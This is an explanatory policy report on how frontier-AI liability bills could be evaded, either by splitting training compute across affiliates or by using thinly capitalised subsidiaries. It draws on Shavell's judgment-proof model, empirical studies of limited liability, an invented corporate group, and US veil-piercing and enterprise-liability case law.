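# Anti-evasion drafting in AI liability bills: split training runs, shell subsidiaries and judgment-proof developers

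## Two ways to escape a developer liability law

Developer liability means that the company that builds an AI model pays for the harm the model causes. Since 2024, legislators in California, Rhode Island and New York, along with one advocacy group, have drafted such laws for the most powerful general-purpose systems. None is in force. The drafts differ considerably in what would trigger a payment, but any such law has two limits. It applies only to the persons it defines, and it can collect only what those persons own.

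Most of the bills apply only above a set amount of computing, so a corporate group might divide the training of one model among several companies to keep each below the threshold. Victims would then have nobody to sue under the statute. Alternatively, the group might accept that one of its companies is liable but keep few assets in it, so that victims could sue but collect little. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Because it cannot lose more than it owns, it also has less reason to spend on safety.

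A developer can use either arrangement without intending to evade the law. Developers often build a new model by training an old one further, and large businesses of every kind hold their operations in separate subsidiaries for tax or financing reasons. This makes drafting harder, because a clause aimed only at deliberate evasion would miss a developer that reached the same position through ordinary planning.

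### How training works, and what 10^26 counts

In these statutes, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model above a certain threshold of size or capability. It is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs.

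Training a language model starts from weights with roughly random values. The developer feeds in text, measures how badly the model predicted the next word, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. The developer can then modify the trained model through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) defines fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of an already trained model by exposing it to additional data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the developer's software strengthens whatever behavior produced a high score. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, so the new model can gain much of the existing model's ability without sharing any of its weights.

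Training can be paused and resumed, which matters legally. A developer can save the weights at any moment and hand them to another team or company, which continues from there. The mathematics is the same whether one firm does all the training or five firms take turns.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one elementary calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, and a compute threshold is the amount above which a law applies. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, which would take a machine performing a billion billion operations per second a little over three years. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the same number appeared in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, where it triggered a duty to report to the federal government.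 Some bills also set a minimum cost, such as H 5224, which requires that the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

Compute is a rough proxy for danger, but it is useful because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do. Its weakness here is that it is a sum of operations, so a statute has to specify whose operations count.

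### What a liable company owes, and what its owners owe

In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to prove that the defendant was careless. Strict liability removes that requirement, so whoever carries on the activity pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. Courts have long applied this rule to blasting and the storage of explosives. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) for extending it to frontier AI, partly because victims cannot see the evidence of carelessness inside developers' laboratories.

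"Strict" liability can mean different rules, though. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) would make a frontier developer liable for all catastrophic harm from a frontier model "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent". H 5224 is narrower. It also disregards the developer's own care, but a plaintiff would still have to argue about the model's fault, because the developer is liable only if the model did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human did it. The developer also has a defence if the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job.

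Under joint and several liability, each defendant liable for a harm owes the victim the whole sum. A defendant that pays can then seek contribution from the others, meaning their fair share. If two companies owe $10 million and one is bankrupt, the victim can collect the full $10 million from the solvent one, which bears the loss from the other's insolvency. The ARCH Act applies this rule to all frontier developers in what it calls the chain of development, the sequence of developers whose work contributed to the harmful model. The rule does little to help victims if none of those developers has enough money to pay.

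Company law determines whether they are all poor. A corporation is a legal person with its own property and debts. Under limited liability, its shareholders, including other corporations, can lose at most what they invested. A company that controls another through ownership is its parent, and the controlled company is a subsidiary. The RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define "affiliate" identically, as a person who controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another, so the term covers parents, subsidiaries and sister companies. A shell subsidiary carries on a risky activity with few assets of its own. Courts sometimes make a parent pay its subsidiary's debts, but not solely because the parent is solvent.

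### The Alder group

An invented corporate group puts these rules together. Suppose that:

- Alder Holdings, the parent, owns $40 billion in assets.
- Alder Training One and Alder Training Two are its subsidiaries, with $500 million each.
- Alder Services, another company in the group, sells access to the finished model.

Training One trains a model with 7×10^25 FLOP and stops. Training Two takes the weights and continues training the same model with another 6×10^25. Each company stays under the 10^26 threshold, but the model's total is 1.3×10^26, which is 30% over. Alder Services puts the model on the market, and it later causes $10 billion of harm. If that harm is property damage, it is ten times the ARCH Act's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic loss, so the accident is clearly large enough to qualify.

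Two questions follow. Is anyone in the group a covered developer? And who pays?

If the statute counts only the operations that each company performed itself, no company is a covered developer and the victims have no claim under it. They can still sue for negligence or under product liability law, but they would face the problems of proof that strict liability was meant to remove. If the statute attributes all 1.3×10^26 operations to Training Two because it finished the model, the victims have a good claim for $10 billion against a company with $500 million. Making Training One jointly liable doubles the available money to $1 billion, which still leaves $9 billion unpaid.

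| Who is liable | Assets within reach | Share of the $10 billion paid |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 0% |
| Training Two | $500 million | 5% |
| Training One and Training Two | $1 billion | 10% |
| Alder Holdings as well | at least $40 billion | 100% |

(These figures are generous to the victims. They assume that the companies still hold their assets when judgment comes and that no other creditor stands in front. They also leave Alder Services out of account.)

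The two questions are separate, and a bill can fail by answering only one of them. If Training One had done all of the work, it would be over the threshold on any reading, but the victims would still get 5%, because a clause that adds up computation does nothing about empty companies. If Alder Holdings had instead run the first stage itself and hired an unrelated firm for the rest, there would be plenty of money but, on the narrow way of counting, still no covered developer. A clause that makes parents liable for covered subsidiaries would not help in that case, since no subsidiary would be covered.

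### The bills, and where each one stands

The first of the texts, California's SB 1047, was vetoed. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, according to the National Law Review. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) records that the State Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024 and that the Senate had Governor Gavin Newsom's veto by 29 September. Newsom objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, and that small models could be just as dangerous, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *California, New York Could Become First States to Enact Laws*. His second objection applies to any compute threshold. SB 1047 is still worth reading because it expressly instructed courts about looking past corporate form.

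After the veto legislators mostly turned away from liability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, observed that the next round of state bills dropped SB 1047's developer liability and concentrated on transparency. Three of these are now law:

- California enacted SB 53 in 2025. Developers above the compute threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, though a committee analysis from the California State Assembly points out that the bill sets no particular standard for what the framework must contain.
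- New York's RAISE Act followed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, by the account in BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.
- Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out its requirement that developers hire an independent auditor every year. It too takes effect on 1 January 2027.

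Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one regulatory template. None of them would compensate Alder's victims. Public authorities enforce them, and the RAISE Act expressly creates no private right of action, which would let an injured person sue for a violation. In New York the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, lists the same figures for Illinois. Three million dollars is 0.03% of the harm in the Alder example. The laws matter here because the drafter of a liability bill is likely to borrow their definitions. These already contain one aggregation rule, a clause that adds companies together before applying a threshold. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains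 that SB 315 counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates to determine whether it is a "large" developer.

Strict liability has survived as a proposal. The ARCH Act, which the Future of Life Institute presented in July 2026, is a model bill, with a blank where the name of the state would go. Anyone who suffered catastrophic harm could sue under it. Its drafters had one kind of evasion firmly in mind, since the text voids contracts that oblige a developer's customers to cover the developer's liability. No legislature appears to have introduced it. (It is a separate text from the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), which would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers.)

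Legislatures have, however, received other strict-liability bills. Rhode Island representatives introduced H 5224 in January 2025. A Senate bill from the same year, also strict and limited to large models, died that June (BillTrack50, *RI S0358*, 2025). In February 2026, two of H 5224's sponsors introduced *H 8052* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026), which makes developers liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised" and has no compute threshold. On Alder's facts, that would solve the 10^26 threshold problem but not the $9 billion one. The bill went to the House Judiciary Committee.

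In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores introduced A8833, which contains the 10^26 and $100 million conditions, in June 2025 (New York State Senate, *Assembly Bill A8833*, 2025). According to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025), the last action on the bill was on 7 January 2026, when it was referred again to the Science and Technology Committee. New Jersey's A5607 has moved further, from one Assembly committee to another in October 2026, but it concerns injuries to chatbot users and applies to chatbots of any size. Its unusually wide definition of a provider includes any "member, affiliate, subsidiary, or beneficial owner", according to the National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, and on its face would cover a parent like Alder Holdings.

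At the federal level, liability exists only in drafts. According to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Stone, 2026), Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 discussion draft would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reported another draft from a House Democrat on 7 October.

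The more developed federal text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would impose disclosure and audit duties and uses the same 10^26 threshold. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a November hearing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). As introduced, it would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. A state strict-liability statute seems to fall outside all three areas, though no court has had occasion to rule on this. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released an outline that would change the clause to let more protective state laws survive, but had not yet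 published the full text. The July wording is therefore the only complete version to test, and its sponsors may well replace it. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and a bill that has not passed by then lapses with the old Congress.

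## Why a company that cannot pay is not deterred

The $9 billion that Alder's victims could not collect from the two training companies also weakened those companies' incentive to prevent the accident. A company deciding whether to buy a safety measure compares the measure's cost with the liability it expects to avoid, and it leaves out damages it could never have paid.

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Lawyers sometimes reserve the term for defendants who own nothing, but Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) applies it to anyone who cannot pay the full amount a court awards. By this definition, a company with $40 billion, such as Alder Holdings, is judgment-proof for a $100 billion harm but not for a $10 billion one.

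### Shavell's model

Shavell starts with an injurer that can make an accident less likely by taking care. Care is costly, and each extra unit reduces the probability of an accident by less than the last. An accident causes a fixed amount of harm, which exceeds the injurer's assets. A court can take all of those assets but no more. The injurer knows this and chooses the level of care that leaves it best off. Shavell initially assumes that it has no insurance.

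In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000, so the larger liability does not lead the injurer to take more care.

The effect of limited assets on care depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, an injurer whose assets fall below a certain level takes no care, and above that level its care rises with its assets. Under negligence, a very poor injurer behaves the same way, but at some level of assets still below the size of the harm, its care jumps to the efficient level, which minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm. The jump occurs because an injurer that takes efficient care owes nothing under negligence, whereas under strict liability care only reduces the chance that it will have to pay.

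Suppose that a developer could spend $60 million on extra testing, which would cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 2% to 1%. Expected harm falls from $200 million to $100 million, so the testing is worth buying. Now let A be the company's assets, up to $10 billion:

- Under strict liability, the company expects to pay 0.02 × A without the testing and 0.01 × A with it. It buys the testing only if 0.01 × A is at least $60 million, so A has to reach $6 billion.
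- Under negligence, assuming that a court would call the omission careless, the company expects to pay 0.02 × A without the testing and nothing with it. A has to reach only $3 billion.

| Company | Assets | Liability avoided under strict liability | Liability avoided under negligence | Buys the testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Training One | $500 million | $5 million | $10 million | Under neither rule |
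| A mid-sized developer | $4 billion | $40 million | $80 million | Under negligence only |
| Alder Holdings | $40 billion | $100 million | $200 million | Under both rules |

Strict liability is therefore more sensitive to thin capital, which is a problem for bills like the ARCH Act that rely on strict liability. The last row also holds only if Alder Holdings is liable. If liability stops at Training One, Holdings can lose no more than the $500 million it has invested there, so the $40 billion group makes the same safety decisions as a $500 million company would.

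The advantage of negligence depends on how often victims can prove carelessness. If they would succeed only half the time, a careless company expects to pay 0.01 × A, and the threshold rises to $6 billion, the same as under strict liability. If they would succeed less often, negligence is the weaker rule. Difficulty of proof is a concern for frontier AI. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* lists the need for provable negligence as one of two ways in which current law falls short.

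The figures also rest on the assumption that spending the $60 million does not reduce the company's assets. Shavell made the same assumption. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper, drops it and reaches the opposite ranking, with more care under strict liability than under negligence. If a company goes bankrupt under strict liability, the money it spent on care would otherwise have gone to its victims, so they in effect bear part of the cost. The correction is tiny in this example because a company that has done the testing goes bankrupt only 1% of the time. It lowers the strict-liability threshold from $6 billion to $5.94 billion and leaves the negligence threshold at $3 billion.

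Thin capital also affects whether a company trains a dangerous model at all. Even with testing, the model in the example has an expected cost of $160 million ($60 million for the testing and $100 million of remaining harm), so it is worth training only if the benefit exceeds that. Training One would skip the testing and expect to pay $10 million in damages, so it would train the model even if the model were worth only $11 million to it.

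Strict liability has the advantage here, at least for rich companies. Under negligence, Alder Holdings would owe nothing for the remaining harm once it had done the testing, so it would train any model worth more than $60 million. Under strict liability, it would also have to pay for that harm, so it would train only models worth more than $160 million.

Training One has little reason to solve the problem by insuring itself, either. If it bought $10 billion of cover, 95% of the premium would pay for losses that it would not otherwise bear. (A legal duty to insure would change this, with complications of its own.)

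### Who is poor, and why

An independent start-up with $500 million would make the same choice as Training One, even if nobody had set it up to avoid liability. It has no parent company, so a clause that makes parents pay would do nothing. Unless the law requires the start-up to secure money for damages before it trains the model, the public carries most of the risk.

Training One is different because the group has the money and has put it elsewhere. If Holdings trained the model itself under strict liability, it would buy the testing and expect to pay $160 million in total. By using Training One, the group skips the testing and expects to lose $10 million, so the arrangement is worth $150 million to the group before anything has gone wrong. Victims' expected uncompensated loss rises from zero to $190 million, which is $40 million more than the group gains, because the accident is now twice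 as likely.

Extending liability to the parent can restore the incentive if the parent thinks it is likely enough to have to pay. Shavell expected such extensions to reduce risk to the degree that the additional defendants have assets at stake and can control the injurer, and a parent company usually meets both conditions. But the group's expected stake reaches the necessary $6 billion only if Holdings sees at least about a 58% chance that a court would make it pay the $9.5 billion that Training One could not. If courts held parents liable only in exceptional cases, the group would still not buy the testing.

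Some harms would exceed what the whole group could pay. If the accident would cause $1 trillion of damage, with the same probabilities, testing that halved the risk would be worth up to $10 billion. Alder Holdings would spend at most $400 million on it, since it has only $40 billion to lose. No clause about affiliates could close that gap, because no affiliate has the money to cover the rest of the damage.

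A court would see the same $500 million on the balance sheets of the start-up and of Training One. For deterrence, whether someone with money controls the company's safety decisions matters more than whether someone kept the company poor on purpose.

### Whether real firms behave this way

Researchers have tested two of the model's predictions outside AI: that businesses will move hazardous work into companies with few assets, and that companies whose owners are protected from liability will take less care. The evidence for reduced care is considerably stronger than the evidence for moving the work.

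The classic study of moving risky work into small corporations is by Ringleb and Wiggins (1990). They studied hazards such as occupational disease, where the damages are large and appear long after the exposure, which gives a firm time to arrange its affairs so that little is left to collect. Using a regression on the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980, they linked the entry of small corporations in risky sectors to changes in liability rules in the early 1970s. *Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks 2002) quotes their estimate that the incentive to evade liability produced "roughly a 20 percent increase" in the number of small US corporations.

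That would be an enormous effect, but the study infers the motive from a pattern of entry. Small firms might also multiply in a hazardous industry because they specialize in dangerous work and do it better or more cheaply, and counting companies doesn't show which are specialists and which are shells. Later evidence is also less clear-cut. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, which compares pollution releases across US states with different liability rules, found that strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of releases. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown.

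Oil shipping seems at first to contradict the prediction. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude off Alaska, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised federal liability and let states impose their own. Twenty of the 23 coastal states set no limit on that liability. Tanker owners warned that single-ship companies with few assets would replace large, responsible carriers.

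Brooks found the reverse. A group of roughly 20 large oil companies carried 28.8% of the crude shipped by water within the United States in 1989 and 62.2% in 1990, and their share stayed above 60% through 1996. Brooks used the United Kingdom, which had no comparable change in its law, as a control. From 1989 to 1990, the large companies' domestic tanker shipments rose by 12% in the United Kingdom and 114% in the United States. The United Kingdom shipments fell back the next year.

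He explains that an oil company might still have to pay for a contractor's spill, in court or through its reputation, and could not observe how careful the contractor was. In his numerical example, hiring a judgment-proof contractor is worthwhile for the company as long as the chance of having to cover the contractor's unpaid damages is below 70%. If the damages double, that threshold falls to about 57%. Higher liability can therefore discourage a firm from using a contractor that cannot pay, if there is a real chance that the firm will have to pay instead.

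Some of this is hard to interpret. The Act became law only in August 1990, so the figure for that year includes more than seven months under the old rules. The large companies' share of the privately owned US tanker fleet also stayed at about 30% until 1991, so they did not double their share of shipments by buying ships. Presumably they operated more chartered ships or used their own more intensively.

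More importantly, the finding concerns outside contractors, but a group like Alder would use a subsidiary. Brooks counted the oil companies' shipping subsidiaries as part of the oil companies. He also reports that many of the companies moved their US shipping into separate subsidiaries after the Act, often under names unrelated to the parent's. Exxon renamed its shipping subsidiary Sea-River, giving the Act as one reason but denying that it was trying to avoid liability. Brooks quotes a 1992 report by the Petroleum Industry Research Foundation that described a "flight to quality" in tankers alongside continued corporate restructuring "to limit the assets at risk".

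So the oil companies may have rejected contractors as a way of limiting liability but adopted subsidiaries for the same purpose. A parent can inspect its own subsidiary and order it to take care, so using one also avoids the problem that, on Brooks's account, made contractors unattractive.

The best evidence on care comes from a change in the law. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which a parent company must pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's toxic sites. The ruling changed the law only in some regions, because appeals courts in the others already applied the narrow standard. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compares plants in the two sets of regions before and after the ruling, using a sample of 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each. It compares plants that have the same parent,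 and plants that use the same chemicals, which removes many other differences between them.

Over the following five years, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic releases to the ground by 5–9% relative to the others. Akey and Appel also found that these plants cut pollution-control work on their production processes, such as modifying equipment, by 15–17%. Output and employment did not measurably change, so the plants were not simply producing more. The effects were largest in the less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's model would predict.

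Specialization is a poor explanation for this result, because the same plants changed their behavior. A parent might instead have moved its dirtiest work between regions, which would inflate the estimate, but then output would probably have moved too. The study is weaker evidence on whether firms create shells, because the subsidiaries already existed. It also covers routine pollution, which a plant produces every year and regulators can measure, and nobody has comparable data on precautions against a rare catastrophe.

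*Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) examines a ruling in the opposite direction, the 2008 *Apex Oil* decision, which made some cleanup obligations harder to shed in bankruptcy. The decision gave lenders a reason to press financially weak borrowers to pollute less. Loans became more expensive for the affected firms, and their pollution fell.

### Frontier developers

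Gabriel Weil of Touro Law is the legal scholar most associated with applying this reasoning to AI, and his main concern is harm in the trillions of dollars. He argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. If so, ordinary damages leave out most of the risk even when the developer is rich and honest. Victims could not collect in full on a judgment larger than the combined value of the companies involved, and in the worst cases there might be no court to issue one.

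His remedy is to charge for the uncollectable risk earlier, through punitive damages when a model causes a smaller, related harm. As a simplified example, suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would leave $1 trillion unpaid, an expected loss of $1 billion. Suppose it also has a 10% chance of causing a related near miss. A $10 billion punitive award after the near miss would make the developer's expected payment equal to that $1 billion.

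Writing for LawAI, a research organization on law and AI, Weil concedes that his plan would not work for risks that are unlikely to produce near misses. It also depends on the defendant being able to pay. Alder Holdings could pay the $10 billion, but Training One could pay only 5% of it. A shell therefore weakens Weil's remedy as much as it weakens ordinary damages, so drafters who adopt his approach would still have to address corporate structure.

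Scholars also disagree about how much AI governance should rely on liability. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) responds to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulators have proper rules. The judgment-proof problem gives their position some support, since a safety rule can directly require the $60 million of testing, however little the company owns. But a regulator would first have to know that the testing was worth requiring, which is difficult because developers usually know more about their models than anyone else does.

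An obvious reply to all of this is that AI laboratories already have plenty to lose. A developer that caused a disaster would lose customers, staff and investors even if no court could make it pay. Brooks calls the equivalent in the oil industry "market liability". According to the insurer Lloyd's of London, Exxon spent $2 billion after the *Valdez* spill to protect its corporate image. (Exxon was suing Lloyd's to recover some of its costs, so Lloyd's had a reason to describe the spending as voluntary.)

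The reply fits easily into Shavell's model, where the incentive to take care depends on everything the decision-maker stands to lose. If the accident would reduce the value of the rest of the Alder group by $5.5 billion, the group stands to lose $6 billion in total, including Training One's $500 million. It would then buy the testing even if no court could hold the parent liable. A loss of that size seems quite plausible for a company whose value depends on public trust.

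Still, this discipline is weaker than it looks. It does not compensate victims, and the loss it imposes cannot exceed the value of the business, so it does little about harms in the trillions. It also depends on the public connecting the accident with the parent, and Texaco took its name off its fleet of 31 tankers after the 1990 Act. In their study of *Bestfoods*, Akey and Appel found that pollution rose particularly strongly at plants with publicly traded parents, although those companies had share prices and reputations to protect. The increase came mainly from plants whose parents were near financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. A laboratory burning through cash to keep up with its rivals might behave similarly.

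No AI developer is publicly known to have set up a thinly funded company to train frontier models in order to limit its liability. The nearest case is xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, which SpaceX bought in February 2026 and kept as a separate, wholly owned subsidiary. Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026) reported that this structure protects SpaceX from xAI's legal liabilities. Its unnamed sources also described a tax advantage for shareholders and a way to avoid repaying billions of dollars of debt. Lawyers told Reuters that such mergers are common. TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) cautions that outside information about the deal is "necessarily indirect or speculative".

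The deal valued xAI at $250 billion, so xAI was not a shell like Training One, but that valuation was not money available to compensate victims. SpaceX paid in its own shares, which went to xAI's shareholders rather than to xAI, and a catastrophe might destroy much of the business that justified the price. Reuters also reported that xAI had inherited or taken on at least $17 billion of debt, whose holders could compete with victims for whatever remained. To collect from SpaceX, victims would need a legal basis for holding the parent company liable as well as its subsidiary.

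## When courts already make a parent company pay

A parent company does not normally owe its subsidiary's debts. American courts make exceptions on three grounds, and the same facts often come up under all of them:

- In veil piercing, the parent owes the money because the subsidiary owes it and the court refuses to treat the two as separate.
- In enterprise liability, a court treats several companies that run one business as a single debtor, so that a claim against one company reaches its sister companies' assets.
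- In direct parent liability, the parent owes the money because of what its own people did. The court leaves the veil alone.

The legal ground Alder's victims choose affects both what they have to prove and how much they can collect. Piercing the corporate veil or direct liability would let them collect from Alder Holdings, which has $40 billion, while enterprise liability might let them collect only from the other subsidiaries.

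### Veil piercing and thin capital

States word the test for piercing the corporate veil differently, but most courts require two things. In *Minton v. Cavaney* (1961), Justice Roger Traynor quoted California's version from earlier cases: the company and its owner must have such unity of interest and ownership that they no longer have separate personalities, and treating the acts as the company's alone must be inequitable. Some courts require fraud or a similar wrong for the second part.

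Unity depends largely on how the owner behaved. Victims would look for evidence that the parent mixed its money with the subsidiary's, ignored the subsidiary's board or took out cash whenever it liked. The injustice generally has to be more than an unpaid judgment, because someone has gone unpaid in every piercing case.

Undercapitalization means giving a company too little money for the business it does. Courts disagree about how much weight to give it, and two cases about small businesses show the range of views.

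In *Minton*, a girl drowned at a public swimming pool in 1954. Her parents won a $10,000 judgment against the company that ran the pool, which had no substantial assets and had lost its lease for not paying rent. They then sued Cavaney, a lawyer who had served as the company's director, secretary and treasurer and was to receive a third of its shares. Traynor wrote that owners are personally liable when they "provide inadequate capitalization and actively participate in the conduct of corporate affairs", and he rejected the argument that this rule covers only contract debts.

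The parents still lost their judgment against Cavaney's estate. He had not been a party to the first lawsuit, so the estate could relitigate the company's negligence and the amount of damages. Alder's victims would therefore be wise to sue Holdings and the training companies together.

In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, Judge Stanley Fuld (1966) required the plaintiff to show more. A taxi had severely injured John Walkovszky in New York City. The cab belonged to one of ten companies in which William Carlton allegedly held stock, each with two cabs and the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance per cab. Walkovszky argued that splitting the fleet this way defrauded the public.

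New York's highest court dismissed the claim against Carlton by five votes to two. Judge Fuld reasoned that the law lets people incorporate specifically to avoid personal liability. If having few assets and minimum insurance were enough to remove that protection, thousands of drivers who each owned one cab through a company would lose it too. If the minimum was too low, the legislature could raise it. Carlton would have been liable if he had been running the business as his own and moving money in and out to suit himself, but the complaint had not alleged this in enough detail.

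Judge Kenneth Keating, dissenting, thought that Carlton had deliberately kept the companies short of capital and drained their income. In his view, the legislature had set the $10,000 minimum to guarantee victims some compensation from people who could not afford more, not to shelter a profitable fleet. Walkovszky later amended his complaint, and only one judge on an appeals panel voted to dismiss it, according to Cetient's *Walkovszky v. Carlton*.

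Fuld's point about the insurance minimum creates a problem for anyone drafting an AI bill. If a legislature required developers to carry $500 million of cover and did nothing else, Holdings could argue that the legislature had already decided how much money Training One needed.

The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because the pool company had almost no assets, while each cab company had at least its cabs and the required insurance. Traynor also built on *Automotriz v. Resnick* (1957), in which the California Supreme Court treated adequate capital as one factor among several. He asked whether the company's capital was "trifling compared with the business to be done and the risks of loss".

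Training One might or might not pass that test. Its $500 million would cover only a small part of the harm, but it is two and a half times the $200 million expected loss in the earlier example. Drownings and traffic accidents are ordinary risks for pools and taxis, so neither court had to decide whether a company must hold enough money for an unlikely catastrophe. Even Keating's proposed rule covered only liabilities certain to arise in the ordinary course of business.

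### How often courts pierce

In *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, Thompson (1991) studied what courts do in practice. He searched the legal database Westlaw for piercing decisions up to 1985 and removed those that did not concern corporate law. For each remaining decision, he and his assistants recorded the outcome, the parties, the type of claim and the court's reasons.

| Cases in Thompson's sample | Number | Share in which the court pierced |
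|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,583 | 40.2% |
| Claims seeking to reach a parent | 386 | 36.8% |
| Claims seeking to reach a sister company | 183 | 41.5% |
| Companies with public shareholders | 9 | 0% |
| Contract claims | 779 | 42.0% |
| Tort claims | 226 | 31.0% |

Most legal scholars had expected courts to pierce the corporate veil more often for tort claimants than for contract claimants, because a bank can check a company's finances and refuse to lend, or ask the parent for a guarantee, while someone hit by a taxi has no such choice. Thompson found that courts pierce more often in contract cases. Misrepresentation explains part of the gap, since it comes up mostly in contract cases and courts almost always pierce when they find it, but a gap remained when he excluded those cases.

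Researchers have disputed this result ever since. Some later counts also found that plaintiffs who had dealt with the company voluntarily did better, while others found little difference between tort and contract claims. In British cases, tort claims have succeeded more often than contract claims. This disagreement makes it unsafe to assume that an American court would favor an AI victim because the victim never agreed to the risk, however good that argument is in principle.

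More recent evidence on parent companies is less encouraging for victims. *The Modern Law of Corporate Groups* (Matheson, 2009) studied only parent-subsidiary cases and found that courts pierced the corporate veil in roughly one in five. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit*, by Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen, combined data on companies of all kinds from studies after Thompson's and found no significant downward trend in piercing rates.

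These percentages don't measure a given parent's chance of having to pay, because most disputes settle and many decisions are never published. Thompson pointed out that if defendants believed undercapitalization led to piercing, they would tend to settle those cases, which would make the published rate for shells look too low. Still, Holdings would have bought the safety testing in the earlier example only if it put its chance of having to pay at about 58% or more, and nothing in these studies suggests that a careful parent would estimate its chances that high.

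Veil piercing may be somewhat less arbitrary than its reputation suggests. *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil* (Gevurtz 2025) examines more than 300 recent decisions to pierce. In about three-quarters of them, the court could rationally have found that the owners had deceived creditors or siphoned assets out of the company.

That pattern would not help most victims of an AI catastrophe. Bystanders do not usually rely on what a developer told them about its finances, so they can seldom argue that it deceived them. Siphoning is a more promising argument, but Holdings has not siphoned anything if it put $500 million into Training One and left it there.

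### Enterprise liability between sister companies

In *The Theory of Enterprise Entity* (1947), the corporate-law scholar Adolf Berle argued that states grant corporations separate legal personality so that people can carry on an enterprise. If the owners divide one enterprise among several corporations on paper, he concluded, courts should treat the whole enterprise as the entity that owes the debt.

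In *Walkovszky*, Fuld used Berle's article to separate two claims that the plaintiff had combined. The first was that each cab company was a fragment of a larger business, in which case the larger business would owe the damages and the companies would be liable to one another's creditors. The second was that Carlton was using the companies to carry on a personal business, which would make Carlton himself liable. Proving that the ten companies operated as one business would not help prove the claim against Carlton.

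The enterprise theory had succeeded in an earlier New York taxi case, *Mangan v. Terminal Transportation System*. Terminal owned no stock in the four companies that held the cabs, but largely the same people owned all five companies. Terminal's name was on the taxis, and it serviced, inspected, repaired and dispatched them. The court made Terminal pay for an accident caused by one of the cabs.

Enterprise liability lets a plaintiff collect only from the assets of the companies it groups together. According to Keating, Carlton's companies had only their cabs, which were apparently mortgaged, and valuable taxi licences that creditors could not seize.

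Alder's victims would have a reasonable enterprise claim. Training One and Training Two trained the same model and Alder Services sells it, so none of the three has much of a business without the others. If they won, the victims would get the $1 billion that the two training companies own, plus whatever Services has, which could be substantial if it has kept the revenue from the model. They could probably collect from Holdings only if it helped to run the business, as Terminal did, rather than merely owning the shares.

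Some courts reject the theory unless there was also some abuse of the corporate form. In *SSP Partners v. Gladstrong* (2008), the Texas Supreme Court refused to make affiliated companies liable for each other's debts simply because they shared things like names, offices and employees. In a state that follows this approach, victims would have to prove something close to an ordinary veil-piercing case.

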